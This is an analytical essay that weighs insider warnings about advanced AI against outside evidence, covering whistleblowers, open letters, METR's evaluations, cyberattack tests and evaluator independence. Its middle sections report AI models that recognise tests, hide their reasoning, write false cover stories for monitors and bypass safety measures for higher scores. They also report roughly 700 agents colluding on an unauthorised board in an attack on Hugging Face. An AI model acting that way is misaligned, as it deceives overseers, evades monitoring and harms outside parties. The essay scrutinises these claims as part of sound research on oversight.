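In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

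The letter said that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction but offered no new evidence of that danger. It was more useful as evidence that companies discouraged their staff from speaking, which reporters could confirm by reading the contracts.

### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that employees had to stay for six before they earned any shares. Anthropic went public about ten weeks after he left.

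"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Mills. He gave up shares he would have earned within two months, though Mills does not say how many or what they were worth. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if frightening talk about AI raises the value of AI companies. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he called for companies to coordinate and perhaps to stop improving their models for a time. He would probably lose money if governments took that advice.

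Some of Coxon's claims are easier to check than his prediction that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills that models know when researchers are testing them and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outside testers can look for this behaviour. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he also wrote that executives and senior researchers play down their fears in the press but express them in private. Outsiders can't verify that without records of those private conversations.

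Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was less specific. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. The two statements are compatible if he thinks racing to build superintelligence is irresponsible in itself. He worried that competition would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models, and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify going faster. His testimony is therefore better evidence about the pressures inside Anthropic than about any misconduct there.

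Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to do so.

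Courts judge a speaker's remarks one at a time, and Hubinger's post is a good example of why. He praises Anthropic's efforts, which helps his employer, but he also admits that the company lacks a plan. That admission hurts a company that markets itself as the careful one, and he made it about ten weeks before its share offering. He leads the work that would produce such a plan, so he is in a very good position to know whether one exists. Colleagues who thought he was wrong could refute him by publishing the plan.

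Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is much harder to test. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next ten years, while someone who thinks the danger negligible considers survival almost certain. The likelihood ratio is about 0.9, so surviving the decade would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at top speed for much longer. But what OpenAI's staff say doesn't necessarily reflect the company's lobbying. In the same Axios article, Alex Bores, the New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

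### A letter that the companies supported

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI progress too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

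The letter asked only for the ability to slow down, though news reports often described it as a call to do so. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi), Mowshowitz admired the wording because people who disagreed about whether to slow down could all sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, signed although he didn't know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ball's signature therefore shouldn't be counted as support for Gao's view.

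The letter had support from company leaders as well as staff. Amodei signed it, as did several of Anthropic's other founders, and the company endorsed it. Altman did not sign, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He also said that any slowdown should not "feel like regulatory capture for anyone" or like collusion among the labs, as The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports.

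Employees at other companies had less encouragement. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined to comment to CNN (Hadas Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), but its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. He and the other signers at Meta and Google probably took a little more risk than those at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed.

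On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask counted signatures and compared them with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 per cent |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 per cent |

Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely to sign the letter as Google's were. They may have seen more alarming results, but they may also have been more worried when they joined, or more willing to sign because their chief executive supported the letter. The low percentages don't show that most employees disagreed, because some may never have received the letter and others may avoid petitions. So the count can't replace a survey of AI researchers.

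### What unnamed staff told Axios

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The article appeared on 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

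Some of Mills's sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold models back even when this was costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

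The number of sources can't show how common these fears are. LinkedIn listed about 16,000 employees across Anthropic and OpenAI in July, and some of Mills's sources worked at neither company. Readers also can't tell how many sources had tested the models themselves and how many had heard about the results from the same few colleagues. They have to rely on Mills to judge this, since she knows who the sources are.

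A week later Amodei confirmed part of the story. As VandeHei and Allen note, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining and pushed back its release schedule for frontier models. This makes the report more credible on the delays, but it doesn't confirm that the models are impossible to control. Outsiders have better evidence that the unreleased models are powerful. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the model.

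The table compares the five pieces of testimony.

| Testimony | Cost to the speaker | Access to evidence | How specific | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | High for Kokotajlo, unclear for others | Good | Specific on contracts, vague on danger | The contracts |
| Coxon, September 2026 | His job and some future shares | Good | Fairly specific on models, less so on Anthropic | Whether models recognise tests |
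| Hubinger, September 2026 | Some risk to his standing at work | Very good | A clear admission and a rough probability | Whether Anthropic can produce a plan |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Very low at Anthropic and OpenAI | Mixed | Vague by design | Who signed |
| Mills's sources, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown, and probably mixed | Fairly specific | The delays, and the rest only with access |

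Coxon and Kokotajlo gave the best evidence of sincerity because they were willing to lose money. Hubinger gave up nothing comparable, but his admission is more informative about the danger because it concerns his own work. The letter has by far the most signatories but provides the least information about what any one of them has seen.

### People who already believed, and people who own shares

Employees may fear AI because of what they have seen at work, or they may have chosen the work because they already feared AI. Anthropic's founders started the company largely out of concern about safety, so it attracts people who share that concern. If most of its researchers would be worried no matter what its models did, their worry is weak evidence about the models.

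Employees may also profit from sounding worried if talk of a powerful product raises the value of their shares, and self-serving bias could make that worry sincere. But this financial motive explains claims that a model is too powerful to release, which may impress investors, better than it explains criticism of the company. Saying that an employer has no plan for controlling its future models, or that its executives would put profit before safety, gives investors a reason to sell.

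Some of these people also published their fears before they had a stake. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei and Chris Olah, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, Hubinger co-wrote a paper on how a model might behave well in training only because it detected that it was being trained.

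The companies did not yet exist, so owning shares in them can't have caused those beliefs. But the early writings do support the other objection, that AI companies are full of people who were worried from the start. Anyone who had read those writings would have predicted that these people would still be worried in 2026.

Looking at which worries came true is a better way to separate the two explanations. *Concrete Problems* warned about systems that earn their rewards by cheating, and Mills's sources describe models that bypass safety measures to get a higher score. Hubinger's paper concerned models that recognise when they are being trained, and Coxon says models now routinely recognise tests. These researchers deserve some credit for predicting the problems, though models that recognise tests and cheat on tasks may still be far from being able to take over the world.

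People who have changed their minds are also more informative than people who were always afraid. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, wrote under *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace of progress was "a shock", which suggests he had not always expected it.

### Insiders who are less worried

Other people who have worked at big AI companies think the fear of extinction is mistaken. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and later led AI research at Baidu, said in 2023 that large companies were encouraging this fear because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S."

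Both men know the technology well, and both have commercial interests. Ng invests in AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap open models and light regulation. LeCun worked for a company that published its models, and he now has a start-up pursuing a different approach from the one behind chatbots. Neither had access to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing in 2026 when he made these remarks, so they can't contradict Mills's sources about how those models behave. They can still dispute whether that behaviour would lead to catastrophe, because the arguments about that don't require inside access.

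Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said governments would have to shut the laboratories down if their models proved unsafe, but he dismissed current fears as a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. Nvidia supplies the laboratories and would lose sales if they slowed down.

Employees who think their colleagues are exaggerating may also be less likely to speak up. A researcher who sees no emergency and keeps working draws no public attention, whereas one resignation over the end of the world drew more than 100 million views. But frightened employees may stay quiet too, to protect their jobs and shares. Public testimony shows that some people inside these companies are seriously afraid, but it is a poor guide to how many.

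### Legal protection for whistleblowers

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity. The "Right to Warn" signatories considered this protection inadequate because building a dangerous AI model may be legal.

California's SB 53 goes further. Since January 2026 it has barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't protect someone who goes to the press. Coxon worked on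 pretraining and published his warning on X, so the law probably wouldn't have protected him.

A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees more broadly, but Congress has not passed it. European Union law can protect people who go public about a breach of EU rules such as the AI Act if the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

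Anthropic's share offering gave its staff another form of protection. Employees of listed American companies are legally protected when they report suspected securities fraud to their managers or the authorities, so an employee who believed that Anthropic had lied to investors about its safety tests could report it with that protection. OpenAI's staff are protected if they report a securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, so an informant may have a financial reason to accuse the company.

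Legal protection makes an individual warning weaker evidence of sincerity, because the speaker risks less by giving it. It also makes silence stronger evidence that there is nothing to report. Suppose ten employees know that their company faked a safety test, and each decides independently whether to report it. If fear reduces each person's chance of reporting to 1 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 30 per cent, the chance that nobody reports it falls to 3 per cent.

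An official who receives an employee's report can also ask for the test results and compare the two, which leaves less need to guess at the employee's motives. The public will learn much less, because the annual summary of employees' reports that California's attorney general must publish under SB 53 from 2027 will be anonymous and aggregated.

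## What people outside the companies have found

A few outside organisations test AI companies' models themselves or read the companies' internal data. They have confirmed much of what Anthropic and OpenAI say about hacking and about agents that break rules. They haven't confirmed the warnings about biological weapons, and nobody knows how to test a prediction of human extinction.

### Hacking

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Developers could check the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The makers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, patched one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

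An attacker who has found a flaw still has to work through the rest of the network. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could do this on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first looking around to taking full control. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts that April, the first model the institute had tested to do so. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement could easily be luck (p = 0.37), but three successes are enough to show that the model can complete the simulated attack.

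The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. The institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Its results support Anthropic's claim that the model could be dangerous in the wrong hands. They don't show how much damage an immediate public release would have done, because that also depends on how quickly defenders could have used the same model to fix flaws in their own systems.

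### Agents that break rules

The companies also warn that AI agents may do harmful things nobody asked them to do. The best-documented example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face reported the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI made up the story to advertise its models.

METR investigated and published its findings that August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

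This confirms that agents can cooperate on a large scale against their developer's wishes. It is weaker evidence that they seek power or freedom, since the attack apparently grew out of the task OpenAI had given them. The 700 participants were also reading one another's messages, so they can't be counted as independent pieces of evidence. METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation and calls the investigation a "partnership" in its *Featured Research*.

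Outsiders have also tested the systems that are supposed to catch such agents. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Two people spent three weeks on the review of OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood Research published in October. If one or two outsiders can find weaknesses that quickly, the companies' own doubts about controlling their models seem justified.

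### Biological weapons

The best public test of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology found no clear benefit. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

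Those percentages represent four and five people respectively. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

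The trial is most useful for judging the warnings of that time. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra precautions because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Hong's results suggest that the danger from complete beginners was small, but they don't cover trained biologists or show what the much more capable models of 2026 can do.

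In the October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's safeguards are strong because the company has "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", and that it had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Those trials may have involved newer models than Hong's did, so the results don't necessarily conflict. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs the company's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has a good reason to keep some details secret, since they could help an attacker, but the public then has little to rely on except the company's own statements.

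### The encryption scare

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum method that solves some of the underlying problems faster than any known method, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. Anthropic said the results did not affect today's security systems in practice, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Anthropic also said its long-term confidence in one family of lattices had fallen, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in a second family.

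Outside experts agreed almost entirely. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, said the attack fell far short of breaking either of the two American standards it concerned, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that an attacker would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits. The observable universe doesn't contain enough atoms to build one. The group still thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

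Anthropic's earlier cryptography claims have also held up. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. HAWK was later withdrawn from the standards process, according to Keyfactor, which sells encryption management software. The full version of AES was unaffected, as Anthropic had said.

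Cryptographers are unusually good at checking such claims because anyone with the training can work through a proof. People who distrust one another can examine the same evidence, as they could with the satellite photographs that ended belief in the missile gap. Keyfactor also lists a paper of 31 July, unconnected with Anthropic, that if correct would have undermined lattice encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Three other researchers refuted it within about two weeks.

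Anthropic handled the announcement less well than the mathematics. It had shared drafts privately that month, and rumours spread. On 29 November Steve Weis, one of its security engineers, posted a link to the review group's new website. The post set off speculation that someone had broken modern encryption, though Weis said it was not an announcement. The next day, hours before the papers appeared, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public.

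Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on commentators who wouldn't wait for the papers. Anthropic could have calmed them on Sunday by saying that no system in use was at risk. But a company trying to frighten people would be unlikely to have published such a plain denial the next day.

The fear continued after the denial. Two days after the papers came out, VandeHei and Allen listed the discovery under "Threat level" in their column urging readers to believe the AI companies. They mentioned that the attack was impractical, but wrote that it had alarmed cryptographers enough to form an emergency group. The group itself advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards, and warned that delay would leave them dependent on older systems that a far smaller quantum computer could break, according to Infosecurity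 Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. The discovery is good evidence that AI can do original mathematics, but it adds almost nothing to the case that AI is about to escape human control.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei's main argument for a speed limit is that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. METR examined this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The table compares the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace before then.

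| METR's measure | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The last row is a reason for caution. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

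Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast, either the employees overrate the help they get or much of the extra work doesn't make the models better. The employees may be sincere, but an outsider who relied on their impressions alone could greatly overestimate the speed-up.

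METR's researchers seem to have found something they did not expect. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not predicted a substantial acceleration. One METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, thought the results showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

Anthropic was less alarming in public than in private. In August it announced that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since the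 company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But if the company inflated its warnings, as Sacks claims, we would expect it to have rounded up.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. A company would want to hide such a roadmap whether it was worried about a race or only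 wanted to win it.

### Extinction

No experiment can show whether a future superintelligence would kill everyone, so people outside the companies can offer only judgements. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran one of the largest surveys in October 2023. It invited researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15 per cent, or 2,778, replied. Asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, they gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Some very high answers raised the average to 16 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on the question's wording.

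Of those who replied, 38 per cent gave such an answer, but the response rate was so low that the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 6 to 91 per cent, depending on what the others think. The realistic range is presumably much narrower, but nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. The survey also wasn't wholly independent of the industry, since many AI researchers work for technology companies.

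The answers weren't very stable either. AI Impacts asked a separate group about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. That was twice the median for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. The survey shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but we can't tell from it whether the real risk is 1, 5 or 20 per cent.

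Forecasters with no special stake in AI have been much less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The AI experts put it at 3 per cent, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, which gives their view of AI progress some extra weight, though predicting a mathematics score is very different from predicting extinction.

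More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, published that February. They concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own. They also said that models had become more likely to recognise tests, which could hide dangerous abilities from evaluators, and that experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control. The report is a summary of research rather than a poll of researchers. It predates both Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

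### How independent are the evaluators?

METR produced much of the outside evidence about AI agents, so its independence matters. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who calls METR "not meaningfully independent" and "not sufficiently staffed", and says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at the company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have supervisors because governments require them, and that monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines.

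METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and evaluations, but it does accept free model access and computing credits. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need company fees to survive, but it does need the companies' permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which were partnerships with developers. The other three tested Chinese models whose weights anyone could download.

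METR has been candid about the effect of this dependence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected how it designed the exercise. For example, METR let companies drop out silently and challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong objection. An earlier statement, excerpted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and didn't claim to provide "meaningful oversight".

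People also move between the companies and the organisations that check them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. The British institute hired its chief scientist from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer from OpenAI, and it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation to test unreleased models. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may go easy on friends or future employers. Karpf's fear that evaluators will leave for much better-paid jobs at Anthropic is reasonable, though he doesn't say how many have done so.

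Amodei promised in September to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started work, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and access to internal systems, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

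| Level | Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named so far | More information | Free, apart from redactions that evaluators can publicly challenge |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

A favourable report is stronger evidence when evaluators are free to publish unfavourable ones. Suppose evaluators write 60 favourable reports and 40 unfavourable ones, and companies block 30 of the unfavourable ones. The public would see 60 favourable reports and 10 unfavourable ones, and would think 14 per cent of reviews had found a problem instead of 40 per cent. At the third level, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought a significant say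 over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

McCandlish says the November study of AI research began earlier and was separate from the embedding, so it is not a fair test of the new terms. The older arrangement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, while the new one lets it require only "narrowly defined" redactions. If most of the key evidence is redacted from METR's next report too, the change will have made little difference.

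Anthropic has kept an important part of its promise, but not all of it. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, calls the original commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent, but says that neither company is providing the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Six researchers may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Large banks, he says, have whole teams of resident examiners.

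The law Amodei proposes would address part of Karpf's objection, because a company could no longer dismiss evaluators when they became inconvenient. But the evaluators still wouldn't be independent if companies chose them. A government could choose them instead and pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, with salaries high enough to keep them from leaving to work for the companies they inspect.
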